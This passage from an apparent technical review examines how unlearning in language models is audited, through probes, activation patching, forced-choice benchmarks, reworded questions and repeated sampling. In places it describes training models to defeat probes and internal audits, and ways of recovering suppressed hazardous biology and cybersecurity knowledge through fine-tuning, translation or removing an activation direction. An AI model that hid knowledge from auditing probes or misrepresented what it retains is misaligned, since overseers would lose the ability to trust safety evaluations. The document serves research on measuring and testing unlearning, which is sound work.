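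Goel and colleagues also ran their audit on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and material related to Harry Potter, and got similar values, such as 0.42 bits for gradient ascent and 0.09 bits for RMU on Llama. They report no retrained model for MUSE, so some of that information may come from the subject or style of the texts.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, show how large such effects can be even with carefully matched texts. They trained probes to distinguish passages a model had memorised from paraphrases it had not, and tested them on held-out passages. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe to separate two sets of unmemorised paraphrases. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B, the control reached an accuracy of about 0.8. The probes for memorised passages beat the control by 0.30 on average across the layers. But a small network with random weights, which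 cannot have memorised anything, also showed a gap of 0.19, more than half the 0.32 gap for its trained counterpart.

### Recognising a topic without knowing the answers

Even a perfect measurement of forget-set membership would not measure hazardous knowledge. One TOFU question in the audit is about the writing style of an invented author, Xin Lee Williams. The probe on the original model gave a probability of 0.92 that this was a forget-set question, and the probe on the unlearned model gave 0.85. Goel and colleagues count the question as a case of residual knowledge, but the probes extracted only the fact that it concerns a forgotten author. The unlearned model may or may not still have information about the author's style.

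Unlearning can create the signal that the audit picks up. A model might produce gibberish only when a forgotten author comes up. It may have lost every fact, but its activations still separate forgotten authors from the rest almost perfectly. If the original model also separated them, the two probes can agree, and the audit counts that agreement as residual knowledge. This happens because redundancy depends on what the two models reveal about Y, regardless of how they encode it. Comparing against the retrained model does not catch this error, because that model never went through unlearning. Some of gradient ascent's 0.41 bits could come from this kind of damage.

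RMU's results suggest that the audit can also underestimate what a model still knows. The audit gives RMU the lowest residual knowledge of the five methods, including 0.08 bits on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* also tested RMU on TOFU with a Llama model of that size, sampling 64 answers to each question. RMU had the highest leakage score of all the methods, at 96.7 compared with 84.3 for the original model. The two papers trained their models separately, so different settings may explain part of the contrast. Still, a model's answers can reveal facts about the authors on the list even if the model doesn't reveal which authors are on it.

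Rupa and Andy found a similar separation inside one model. At one layer of a 70-million-parameter model, they removed the direction in the activations that their probe used. The probe's advantage over the control at that layer fell from 0.64 to 0.16, but the model still reproduced the memorised passages, with a loss of at most 0.12 nats (0.17 bits) per token. So the signal that marks a passage as memorised is largely separate from the mechanism that reproduces it.

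For hazardous knowledge the problem is worse than on TOFU, because the topic alone reveals membership. Any competent language model can distinguish the biology papers in RMU's forget set from the Wikipedia text in its retain set, even if it was never trained on a dangerous paper. A membership audit would therefore measure close to the maximum information both before and after unlearning, and in the retain model as well.

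Goel and colleagues list the restriction to membership as a limitation and suggest that others look at specific sensitive attributes. Their framework allows this, since Y can be any variable. If Y is the right answer to a question, the residual part would be the knowledge of the answer that both models share.

### Probes that generate answers

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* does take the answer as its target, though without the decomposition. Its probe starts as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer, is attached to an earlier layer, and is trained on 80% of the forget-set questions and answers. The probe then writes answers to the remaining 20%. One question about a news story asks in which year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a party. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but a probe attached three layers before the end of the same model correctly answered 2005.

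On TOFU, such probes recovered more of the forgotten information than the unlearned models revealed in their own answers, for almost all the unlearning methods. The probe results were compared with the unlearned model's output and with the original model, and adding a retain model would make the comparison more convincing. The TOFU forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors, so unless the split keeps all the questions about an author together, the probe is trained on some facts about an author and tested on others. Knowing an author's birthplace, for instance, makes it easier to guess the author's language and themes.

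Developers can also train a model to defeat probes. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes PARS, which trains probes at several layers to recover the forget set while changing the model so that they fail. On TOFU, PARS had the lowest leakage over 64 sampled answers, but its score of 73.7 was not far below the original model's 84.3. In earlier work on fair decisions, data protected against one kind of adversary network was often vulnerable to another. An audit of a model trained against probes therefore needs a kind of probe that its training did not include.

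After Rupa and Andy trained models against their own probe, a new probe fitted to some passages and tested on others got nearly every label wrong. An auditor who reported its accuracy, close to zero, would conclude that the signal was gone, although reversing the probe's answers would make nearly all of them right. They recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy. This correction raises the accuracy that chance can produce, especially with few passages and a choice of several layers. With shuffled labels, their highest corrected accuracy across five layers was above 0.929 in one trial out of 20.

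### Totals that should be equal

Goel and colleagues' results are also internally inconsistent. By their second equation, unlearned plus residual knowledge equals I(Y; B), the information about membership that the original model's activations contain. The unlearning method does not affect this quantity, because B comes from the model before unlearning. Every row of the table should therefore have the same total for a given original model and set of texts, but the totals for Llama range from 0.63 bits for gradient ascent to 0.89 bits for RMU.

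Rounding could account for a difference of only about 0.01. The discrepancy doesn't look like random error either, because the totals tend to rise as residual knowledge falls. Goel and colleagues report eight sets of results, covering TOFU, MUSE and two smaller models, and RMU has the largest total in all eight.

One possible explanation is how they calculated unlearned knowledge, which they write follows from the equations once they have the redundant part. If they subtracted I(Y; U) from I(Y; B, U), they would have obtained the part unique to the original model plus the synergistic part. The synergistic part can differ between methods, and in that case it would account for at least 0.26 bits of RMU's unlearned knowledge on Llama. Alternatively, they may have retrained the original model's probes for each method and obtained different losses.

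The ranking of methods by residual knowledge still holds, since residual knowledge is estimated directly. The share of the original knowledge that a method removed is much less certain. Gradient ascent retains 65% of the original information if the total is 0.63 bits, and 46% if it is 0.89 bits.

### How far the lower bound holds

Goel and colleagues begin their argument with Fano's inequality, which relates a probe's error rate to the information in the activations Z. They print it as

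P(error) ≥ (H(Y) − I(Y; Z) − log 2) / log 2

A label with two values has an entropy of at most log 2, so the right-hand side is never above zero. The inequality then implies only that an error rate cannot be negative. A sharper version for two labels is h(P(error)) ≥ H(Y) − I(Y; Z), with everything in bits. If members and non-members are equally common and a probe errs 10% of the time, the activations must carry at least 0.53 bits about membership. Goel and colleagues are therefore right that an accurate probe implies information in the activations, but the formula they print does not support that conclusion.

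They also describe their estimate of residual knowledge as a lower bound on the true value. This would be right if the probes had to agree exactly, because a richer family of probes could only lower the loss and so raise the estimate. Relaxing that condition can push the estimate above the true redundancy. The pair of probes that agrees exactly is still available and incurs no penalty, but other pairs may achieve a lower total of loss and penalty by disagreeing a little.

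With β at zero, the probes need not agree, so the estimate of redundant information can be far too high. Suppose the original model carries 0.8 bits about a balanced label and a retrained model carries none, which means the redundant information is zero. The probes' losses are then 0.2 bits and 1 bit, which average 0.6 bits. Subtracting this from the label's 1 bit of entropy gives an estimate of 0.4 bits. In Kleinman and colleagues' puzzle with no shared information, the estimate was 0.006 bits, a tiny error in the same direction.

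The audit paper does not give its value of β. Its result for the retrained model suggests that the penalty was not too weak, because a weak penalty would have produced a figure far above 0.002. The result does not rule out the opposite failure, in which both probes settle on a constant output, because a constant output is the right solution for a retrained model. On another model, the same failure would lead to an underestimate of residual knowledge.

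Overfitting can also raise an estimate, as Kleinman and colleagues warn. The activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model have 4,096 dimensions, and a linear probe with that many inputs can usually fit any labels on about as many texts. TOFU has fewer questions than that, so only the loss on held-out texts is informative.

Goel and colleagues defend lower bounds on practical grounds. They argue that audits mainly serve to detect risk, and that if at least 0.4 bits remain, the unlearning has failed, whether or not the true amount is higher. They add that residual knowledge correlates with the success of attacks. Their argument justifies rejecting a model, provided the estimate really is a lower bound. But they also suggest that residual knowledge near zero could be "a robust certificate of unlearning", which a lower bound cannot provide because the true amount may be higher.

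Pimentel and colleagues' inequality implies that a single probe on the unlearned model is enough for a sound lower bound, apart from sampling error. The second probe is useful only for finding out whether the original model revealed the same thing.

### What the activations leave out

All these probes look for information that a model has already computed, so they can miss a fact that is in the weights but does not appear in the activations. Deeb and Roger made the same objection to the WMDP probes. Goel and colleagues leave an audit of the weights to future work. They also tested only facts that the models had learned in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such tests can make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts from pretraining. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, object that probes must themselves be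 trained and do not test by intervention whether the knowledge is recoverable.

Even a stronger probe can miss knowledge that remains in the weights. Suppose a model looks up a virus's properties in its twentieth layer, but only when the seventh layer passes on the virus's name in the usual form. If unlearning scrambles the seventh layer's output, the lookup never happens, so no later activation contains the answer and no probe trained on other facts can read it there. The twentieth layer's weights are unchanged, and the answer returns as soon as something restores the seventh layer's signal.

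## Moving activations between models

To test whether a scrambled early signal is all that keeps a fact from reaching the output, a researcher can repair the signal with activation patching. This method replaces some of a model's activations with activations from another run, lets the model finish its computation, and measures how the output changes. In its older form, both runs use the same model on different prompts, for example one with a person's name intact and one with the name obscured by noise. In unlearning research, both runs use the same question, and the activations come from a second model. An unlearned model has the same number and width of layers as the original, so activations can move between the two without an adapter. Patching involves no training, so there is no probe that could have memorised its labels.

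### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues patch activations into the original model and turn the result into a metric, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). They use TOFU's largest forget set. In each answer they mark the words that state the fact, such as "Seoul, South Korea" in a sentence about where an author was born, because a model can often predict the other words from grammar alone. They run the question and the correct answer through the original model and record s_full, the average log-probability of the marked tokens.

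They then replace the original model's activations at layer l with the retain model's, at the positions where the model predicts the marked tokens. The original model's later layers process the replacements, and the average log-probability becomes s_ret(l). A second pass does the same with the unlearned model's activations and gives s_unl(l). The two drops are

Δ_ret(l) = s_full − s_ret(l)

Δ_unl(l) = s_full − s_unl(l)

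A large Δ_ret(l) means that the original model's activations at layer l contain something about the fact that the retain model's activations lack. The erasure ratio at that layer is

r(l) = Δ_unl(l) / Δ_ret(l), limited to the range 0 to 1

At 0, the unlearned model's activations are as useful to the later layers as the original's own. At 1, they are no more useful than those of a model that never saw the fact. Lee and colleagues leave out layers where Δ_ret(l) is 0.05 or less, because dividing by a tiny number would amplify noise. They weight the remaining layers by Δ_ret(l):

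UDS = Σ Δ_ret(l) r(l) / Σ Δ_ret(l)

Because the weights cancel the denominators of the ratios, each question's score is the total drop caused by the unlearned model's activations, after the limits are applied, divided by the total drop caused by the retain model's activations. A model's score is the average over all questions.

One of the paper's examples shows the calculation. The correct answer is "historical fiction", and the unlearning method, IdkDPO, trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to it. The table gives five of the 16 layers, numbered from 0. The last column gives the same ratio for the logit lens, a simpler method that feeds a layer's activations directly into the model's final output stage.

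| Layer | Δ_ret | Δ_unl | Ratio, UDS | Ratio, logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

The drops add up to 0.862 for the unlearned model, counting the negative one as zero, and 4.249 for the retain model, which gives a score of 0.20 for these five layers. The score for all layers is 0.209. About four fifths of the original model's advantage over the retain model remains in the unlearned model. The last layer has 40% of the weight in this table. Patching there replaces almost everything that determines the output, so a good part of the score reflects how the unlearned model behaves rather than knowledge that its outputs don't show.

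A model's average UDS can hide large differences between kinds of fact. The IdkNLL method trains a model to answer "I don't know" to every question about the forgotten authors. One model trained this way has a UDS of 0.076 overall, but 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and less than 0.05 on names, book titles and biographical details.

### How well the scale holds up

TOFU comes with retain models trained without 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Their training data omits 10%, 50% or all of the facts in the largest forget set. Lee and colleagues scored each model as if it were an unlearned model.

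| Share of the forget set unseen | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The top and bottom rows had to come out this way because the top row patches the original model into itself and the bottom row compares the baseline with itself. Only the middle two rows test the metric, and an ideal metric would give 0.10 and 0.50 there. The results are close, but the 0.15 on the smaller models suggests that facts a model has seen can still score above zero if the model comes from a different training run. An average of 0.50 also doesn't show that the metric gave 0 to the known facts and 1 to the unknown ones, since giving every fact 0.5 would produce the same average.

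### Twenty metrics compared

Lee and colleagues compared UDS with 19 other metrics on faithfulness and robustness, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. To test faithfulness, they calculated how often each metric correctly ranks a random model trained with the forget set against a random model trained without it, using 30 models of each kind. To test robustness, they took 150 models unlearned with eight methods and either compressed the weights to 4 bits or trained the model for one pass on the forget set. A robust metric should barely change after compression, and after training it should change by as much as it does for the retain model. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which one very low result can pull close to zero.

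| Metric | Faithfulness | Stability under compression | Stability under retraining | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| Overlap with the correct answer (ROUGE) | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
| Representational similarity (CKA) | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, is nearly as faithful as UDS but changes a lot when retraining brings hidden knowledge back to the output. The faithfulness test is easier than a real audit because none of its 60 models was unlearned, so none was trained to hide the facts it had learned. A score of 0.77 best separates the models that learned the facts from those that didn't, and Lee and colleagues suggest using it as the threshold for calling a model's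 knowledge erased.

CKA (centred kernel alignment) did worst. It compares how similar a set of texts are to one another in two models' activations. As a metric of unlearning, it treats a closer match to the retain model's pattern of similarities as more thorough erasure. But unlearning can rearrange activations without removing any facts, and it can move them towards the retain model's pattern or away from it. A single pass of training also shifts the whole pattern, which explains the 0.013.

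*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also argues that measures of structure ignore what a network does with its activations. It warns that tests of function can mislead too, because two networks joined by a trained connector can perform well even when the connector produces activations quite unlike any the receiving network normally gets. UDS has no connector to train, so it can't produce a good result in this way, but it can produce a misleadingly bad one if a damaged model's activations are unlike anything the original model's later layers usually process.

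### A reader that cannot adapt

UDS can be expressed as usable information for one fixed reader, the original model's later layers. The patched activations are the evidence and the marked words are the target. Rearranging the erasure ratio, before limiting it, gives the share of the knowledge that remains at layer l:

1 − r(l) = (s_unl(l) − s_ret(l)) / (s_full − s_ret(l))

This has the same form as Jeon and colleagues' Information Difference Index, but uses one reader's log-probabilities instead of estimates of mutual information.

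A single reader isn't a valid predictive family, because it cannot ignore the evidence. If unlearning has scrambled the activations, the reader may do worse than guessing. Any family that includes this reader has a loss at least as low, so a low loss is sound evidence that anyone who has the reader can recover the answer. A high loss may only mean that the activations are in an unfamiliar form. The choice of reader made a large difference in the "historical fiction" example, where the erasure score was 0.801 with the logit lens and 0.209 with UDS, because the later layers could still use activations that the output stage alone could not.

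*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the receiving model has learned a fact, its later layers may supply it, so a successful patch doesn't show that the patched activations contained it. This risk is real for UDS because the receiving model knows the facts and UDS replaces activations only where the model predicts the marked words. The later layers can still use the original model's own activations for the question, including those for the author's name.

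The retain model corrects for most of this. If the original model can supply a fact whatever activations it receives, Δ_ret is small and the layer has little or no weight. The correction could still fail if the unlearned model's activations no longer encode the answer but still identify the author. That might be enough for the original model to produce the fact from its own weights, and UDS would count the fact as knowledge the unlearned model retained.

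Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by patching activations into a retain model. On TOFU, their 8-billion-parameter retain model predicted 61% of the tokens in the forgotten answers, many of which follow from context. When it received a single activation vector from the original model, it predicted all of them. This is expected for a patch at the last layer, which replaces nearly the whole computation. It is more informative that patching often succeeded from an earlier layer, and that this layer varied widely between answers. Kim and colleagues wanted to decide where unlearning should intervene, so they took the activations from the original model. With activations from an unlearned model, the same design would measure what those activations contain without help from a model trained on the answers.

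### Whether an adversary has this reader

A developer has the original model's later layers, but an adversary rarely gains from them. If the original model is public, the adversary can question it directly and doesn't need the unlearned version. If the original was never published, the adversary doesn't have those layers.

RMU is a partial exception because it updates only three layers, so the layers after them in the published model are identical to the original's. An adversary therefore has most of the reader. But those layers already receive the scrambled activations in normal use and fail to produce the answer. The adversary would have to repair the activations or train the later layers to work with them, and UDS doesn't measure how much work that takes.

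UDS may still predict how easily knowledge comes back. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained unlearned TOFU models on some of the forgotten authors and counted how many answers about the others returned. Two models with a UDS of 0.97 and 0.99 regained 2.5% and 0% of the answers, while two with 0.34 and 0.17 regained 80% and 69.5%. UDS was less informative between these extremes. An IdkDPO model with a UDS of 0.81 regained 2%, but models at 0.76 regained 38.7% on average. The models at 0.76 had been trained to lower their score on a different internal audit, which checks the middle layers for the forgotten author's name. Across the models compared, that audit and UDS had a correlation of −0.72, which is negative because the audit measures access and UDS measures erasure.

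### Without a retain model

There is usually no retain model for knowledge from pretraining, so Lee and colleagues suggest using Δ_unl alone, averaged over all layers and questions. On their 150 models, this gave almost exactly the same ranking as UDS, with a correlation of 0.994. But Δ_ret doesn't depend on the unlearned model, so it was the same for all 150, and leaving it out could hardly have changed the ranking much. The result supports comparing methods on one original model and one forget set, but not across forget sets. Without Δ_ret, it is also impossible to tell whether a drop of, say, 0.8 means that unlearning removed everything or only half.

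Training a retain model from scratch would not necessarily solve the problem. TOFU's retain model and original both start from the same pretrained Llama, so their activations are arranged in much the same way. Two networks pretrained separately usually arrange theirs differently, so patching activations from one into the other would disrupt the computation even for facts that both have learned. This would inflate Δ_ret and make the unlearning look less thorough than it is. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could have this problem too.

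The older form of patching suggests a substitute, which is to run the original model on the same question with the pathogen's name blurred or replaced. Its activations would fit the later layers but lack the specific fact. They would also lack harmless knowledge about the pathogen, so the baseline would be too low for any question that general biology helps to answer. Nobody appears to have tried this baseline with UDS, which Lee and colleagues tested only on TOFU.

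### From the original model into the unlearned one

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, patched in the opposite direction and studied knowledge from pretraining. They compared the original Zephyr-7B with three versions of it, unlearned with RMU, ELM and SimNPO. At a chosen layer, they replaced the unlearned model's activations at every token with the original's. This amounts to running the original model up to that layer and the unlearned model from there on.

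On 100 WMDP biology questions, the original model scored 70%, RMU 26%, ELM 24% and SimNPO 53%. Patching in the original's activations at layer 6 restored RMU to the original's accuracy, even though two of RMU's three altered layers, 7 and 8, still ran afterwards. ELM recovered gradually and needed the original's version of almost all its altered layers. SimNPO, which changes the whole network, reached the original's accuracy when the patch was between layers 11 and 13. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions hardly changed.

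This recovery doesn't show that the unlearned models kept the facts, because the activations came from the original model, which can already answer the questions. A patch at the last layer would make even a model never trained on biology give the original model's answers. Sharma and Trivedi acknowledge this, and in appendix B.6 they try to separate what the unlearned models kept from what the patch supplied, using the full set of 1,273 questions.

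One control gives the original model the same question with the options in a different order, so that the right answer has a different letter. After a patch at layer 6, RMU chose the correct letter for the original model's version 60.6% of the time and the correct letter for its own version 12.6% of the time. Sharma and Trivedi conclude that the original model's activations carry the answer. But the patch replaces the activations at every token, which discards everything the unlearned model had computed from its own version. The unlearned model therefore had to follow the original model's option order, whether the patch supplied the answer or only a readable question.

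Two more of their results suggest that, for RMU, the patch mostly supplied a usable representation of the question. When they patched only the last token, from which the model gives its answer, accuracy stayed at 30.7%, so the answer had not yet reached that position. They also put single layers of the original model back into the RMU model, which raised accuracy to 63% with layer 6 alone and 62% with layer 7 alone, close to the original's 65%. Probably either layer can restore a usable signal and the facts are in the layers that RMU never altered, since layers 6 and 7 are unlikely to each store all the missing biology. Patching in early activations from a model that had never learned the biology would be a cleaner test, because if they restored the answers, the facts could only have come from the unlearned model.

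The other control uses only the unlearned model. Sharma and Trivedi calculated the average difference between its activations on biology questions and on general-knowledge questions, and removed that component at one layer. On 891 held-out questions, RMU's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 48.9% and ELM's from 24.1% to 39.4%, with no loss of general knowledge. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. The procedure doesn't supply the answers, so the unlearned models must have had information about which options were right.

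Some of that information may not be hazardous biology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and a model that regains the ability to read the options can use such cues again. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that options such as "All of the above" are right most of the time. It also found that a small model answered 172 of the questions correctly in every order of the options, and still did so for 39 of them when it could not see the question.

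### Two linear probes, two verdicts

Sharma and Trivedi also trained two kinds of linear probe on each model's activations, one to predict the letter of the right answer and one to predict whether a given option is correct. The table compares the probes' accuracies with the models' own and gives bits per question, using the earlier conversion.

| Model | Own answers | Letter probe | Option probe | Bits, letter probe | Bits, option probe |
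|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65% | 67% | 63% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| RMU | 30% | 33% | 48% | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| ELM | 24% | 32% | 51% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| SimNPO | 46% | 53% | 59% | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The calculation of bits for the option probe assumes that guessing scores 25%. Sharma and Trivedi give that chance level for the letter probe, where shuffled labels scored 23% to 28%, but give none for the option probe. Chance is 25% if the probe rates all four options and the highest-rated one counts as its answer. If each option is scored as a separate yes-or-no judgement, always saying "wrong" scores 75%, which is better than even the original model's result.

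A third design, which *LUMOS* (2026) uses for a similar probe, takes one right and one wrong answer per question, so chance is 50%. RMU and ELM would then be at chance, and both probes would indicate that almost nothing remains. Chance is most plausibly 25%, because the original model's 63% is close to its own accuracy of 65%. A model that finds the right option among four 65% of the time should do clearly better than 63% when half the examples are right.

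On that reading, the two probes give very different results. RMU and ELM keep 3% to 4% of the information in the original model's activations when measured with the letter probe, which matches the near-chance results that led Li and colleagues to conclude that RMU does more than mask knowledge. With the option probe, RMU keeps nearly 40% and ELM nearly half. Both probes are linear and read the model's activations, so "a linear probe" is too vague a description of the observer.

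The letter probe can succeed only if the activations link the right answer to its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) presents evidence that models select the content of an answer before attaching the letter. Unlearning that disrupts the second step would hide the answer from the letter probe but not from the option probe. The option probe is also easier to train because it needs one set of weights instead of four, and each question can provide four training examples.

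A less worrying explanation for these scores is that the probe uses test-taking cues. An option's length should be easy to read from the activations on that option, and RMU's 48% and ELM's 51% are only 2 and 5 points above the score from always choosing the longest option. A control with shuffled labels would not reveal whether the probe relies on such cues, but running the same option probe on a model that never learned the biology would.

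The letter probe does better on the original model, while the option probe does better on all three unlearned models. An adversary who can train one can train both, so the predictive family should include both. The result to report for RMU is then the option probe's 48% minus the same probe's score on a model without the hazardous knowledge.

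## What behavioural benchmarks measure

A behavioural benchmark uses only a model's output, whereas probing and patching use its activations. It gives the model a fixed list of questions in one prompt format and scores the answers to which the final layer assigns the highest probability. It is the weakest adversary considered so far, because it trains nothing and interprets each answer literally, like the observer who gained zero bits from the model with the scrambled letters. It provides the first point on a curve of recoverable bits against budget.

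Benchmarks have several advantages. They take little compute, because the model only has to read each question once. Research groups can compare their results, since Li and colleagues and most later researchers use the same public software, which fixes the wording of the prompts. Benchmarks are also close to ordinary use, because most people who want something from a model ask for it. And if an unlearned model still answers well, a probe or further training cannot have taught it the facts, because benchmarks use neither.

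### How forced-choice scoring works

Software that scores a multiple-choice benchmark such as WMDP usually gives the model the question and the four options, compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token, and records the most probable letter as the answer. The model writes no text, and the software ignores every other token. Suppose a model gives A 0.4%, B 0.3%, C 0.2% and D 0.1%, and puts the other 99% on tokens that begin gibberish. The software records A, although a person who asked the question would almost always get gibberish.

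A model can score at chance and still have the knowledge, most clearly when the unlearning method does not change the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) steers Zephyr-7B's activations away from the unwanted topic while the model runs. Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, and general knowledge hardly changed. Every fact was still in the weights, and anyone who had them could have turned the steering off.

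The scoring rule also affects the result. Li and colleagues' RMU version of Zephyr-7B scores 31.2% on the biology questions under forced choice. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested the same published model but counted unanswered questions as wrong, and reported 14.6%. The model was right on 39.1% of the questions it answered, so it must have answered about 37% of all the questions. If it had guessed on the rest, it would have scored about 30%, close to the forced-choice figure.

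In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original Zephyr-7B chose it for 12.4% of the biology questions, the model unlearned with RMU for 62.5% and the model unlearned with NPO for 94.2%. Without this option, all three would have had to choose one of the other four answers every time.

Scores below chance cause a different problem. *EvoMU* (2026) measures forgetting as one minus the accuracy, so a model that gets every question wrong receives a perfect score. But each wrong answer rules out one option, which gives 0.42 bits per question to anyone who knows that the model is always wrong. A model that had lost the facts would score no lower than chance, apart from sampling error.

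### When the score comes back

A small single-author project from 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret a rise in the score. It tested six published versions of Llama-3-8B, each unlearned on the WMDP biology material with a different method. The original model scored 73.2%. The RMU version scored 28.1%, then 69.5% after further training on school arithmetic problems. By the earlier conversion, it rose from practically zero to 0.63 bits per question, compared with 0.74 for the original. Arithmetic problems contain no virology, and the model's general knowledge fell slightly during the training, so most of the recovered answers must have come from knowledge already in the model.

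The version unlearned with gradient difference is harder to judge. After the arithmetic training, its biology score rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its score on a general-knowledge exam also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. Before that training it could not answer questions on any subject, so its low biology score was no evidence that it had lost biology in particular.

In a separate test, the project compared the models' activations with the original model's to find a single direction, then removed it from the models' activations. The RMU version's accuracy rose to 53.9%. The author then had the models write out answers to some of the questions on which their choice had changed. The written reasoning supported the correct option in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for a variant of RMU. In the other cases, the text contradicted the chosen option, was irrelevant to it or made no sense.

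Lucky guesses explain part of this shortfall. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, an accuracy of 53.9% means that it knows about 39% of the answers and guesses another 15% correctly, so more than a quarter of its right answers are guesses. General damage to the models also contributes, because even on questions that the two models had answered correctly all along, their reasoning supported the answer only 60% to 63% of the time. The samples were small and one person classified them, so the exact percentages matter less than the gap between how often the models chose the right letter and how often their reasoning supported it.

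This gap is widest in the NPO version. Removing a direction raised its score from 26.6% to 56.4%, but its written output remained incoherent whatever the prompt. The score is too high to be chance on more than a thousand questions, so the letter probabilities carried information about the right options, though some of it may have been test-taking cues. An observer who can see token probabilities could use that information, but one who can only read the replies could not.

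### Multiple choice and cloze questions

A multiple-choice prompt includes the right answer among the options, and the model has to recognise it. A cloze prompt contains only the question. The software calculates how probable each of the four answers is as a continuation, corrects for its length, and records the most probable one. Because the options never appear together in the prompt, the model can't compare them and pick the one that looks most like a right answer.

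Seeing the answer options makes a large difference to scores on WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the biology options without the questions, and the models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. The researchers then built a cloze version from 1,076 of the 1,273 questions, leaving out those that make sense only with the options, such as any with "all of the above". Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4% on the full multiple-choice set and 46.3% on the cloze set, or 0.71 and 0.15 bits per question.

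The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data scored 40% to 41% on the full multiple-choice set but about 25% on the cloze set. So a competent model that lacks the facts should still score well above 25% on the WMDP biology multiple-choice questions. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B scores about nine points lower than the filtered models. The models differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that RMU also damages a model's ability to read the options and exploit their patterns.

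Cloze scores can understate what a model knows. A model may know a fact but give a wrong answer a higher probability because the wrong answer uses more familiar words, or because the model would have phrased the right one differently. This may explain much of Llama's drop. So although a high cloze score is better evidence of knowledge than a high multiple-choice score, a low cloze score is weaker evidence of ignorance than a low multiple-choice score.

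### Rewording the question

One way to strengthen a benchmark is to ask its questions in different ways. In 2024 Doshi and Stickland put five answered questions from another subject before each test question, and also tried replacing technical terms, rewriting questions as poems and translating them. They tested RMU and LLMU (a method based on gradient ascent) on two models.

Their best-known result is a 1,750% rise in accuracy for an LLMU version of Llama 3, whose score on the cybersecurity questions went from 1.0% to 17.8% when they were translated into Farsi. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because the model usually failed to answer. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer is more informative. After translation, it answered about 38% of the questions and got 46.8% of those right, while the original model scored 46.6% on the full set in English. *ICCU* (2026) gives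 the size of the cybersecurity part as 1,987 questions, so the model answered roughly 750. These may have been the easier ones, but the model had clearly kept much of the knowledge.

Rewording the questions recovered much less knowledge from models unlearned with RMU. The highest accuracy on the biology questions was 29.3%, for Zephyr-7B with the questions in Hindi. But Doshi and Stickland restored the model's accuracy to 65.7% by training it on ordinary web text, so an auditor who only reworded the questions would have wrongly concluded that RMU had removed nearly all of the knowledge.

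Later work searches for prompts automatically. In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) generated prompt endings that made models output details of the books, although other evaluations had judged those models successfully unlearned.

### The worst of many answers

Most benchmarks that ask for written answers let the model write only one, choosing the most probable token at every step. People who use a chatbot usually get a random sample from the model's probabilities and can ask again. The metric leak@k, which Reisizadeh and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures what k attempts reveal. If S₁ to S_k are the scores of k sampled answers to a question, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a full one, then

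leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

If every answer is simply right or wrong, this is the probability that at least one of the k is right. To estimate it, Reisizadeh and colleagues draw n = 200 answers per question and count the number c that leak. The estimate is the probability that a random selection of k of the 200 contains at least one of those:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of the 200 answers leak, leak@1 is 1% and leak@128 is 87%. An average over single answers would hardly register this question.

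Averages can also hide larger changes on individual questions. An NPO model leaked on 19% of TOFU questions when it always chose the most probable token. With sampling, the average leak rate was 20.5%, but the questions that had not leaked before now leaked 10.7% of the time, and those that had leaked did so only 62.4% of the time.

The table gives results for TOFU on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. An answer counts as a leak if a second model judges that it implies the correct one. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, which repeatedly samples answers from the model and adds the leaking ones to the forget set.

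| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| Retain model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

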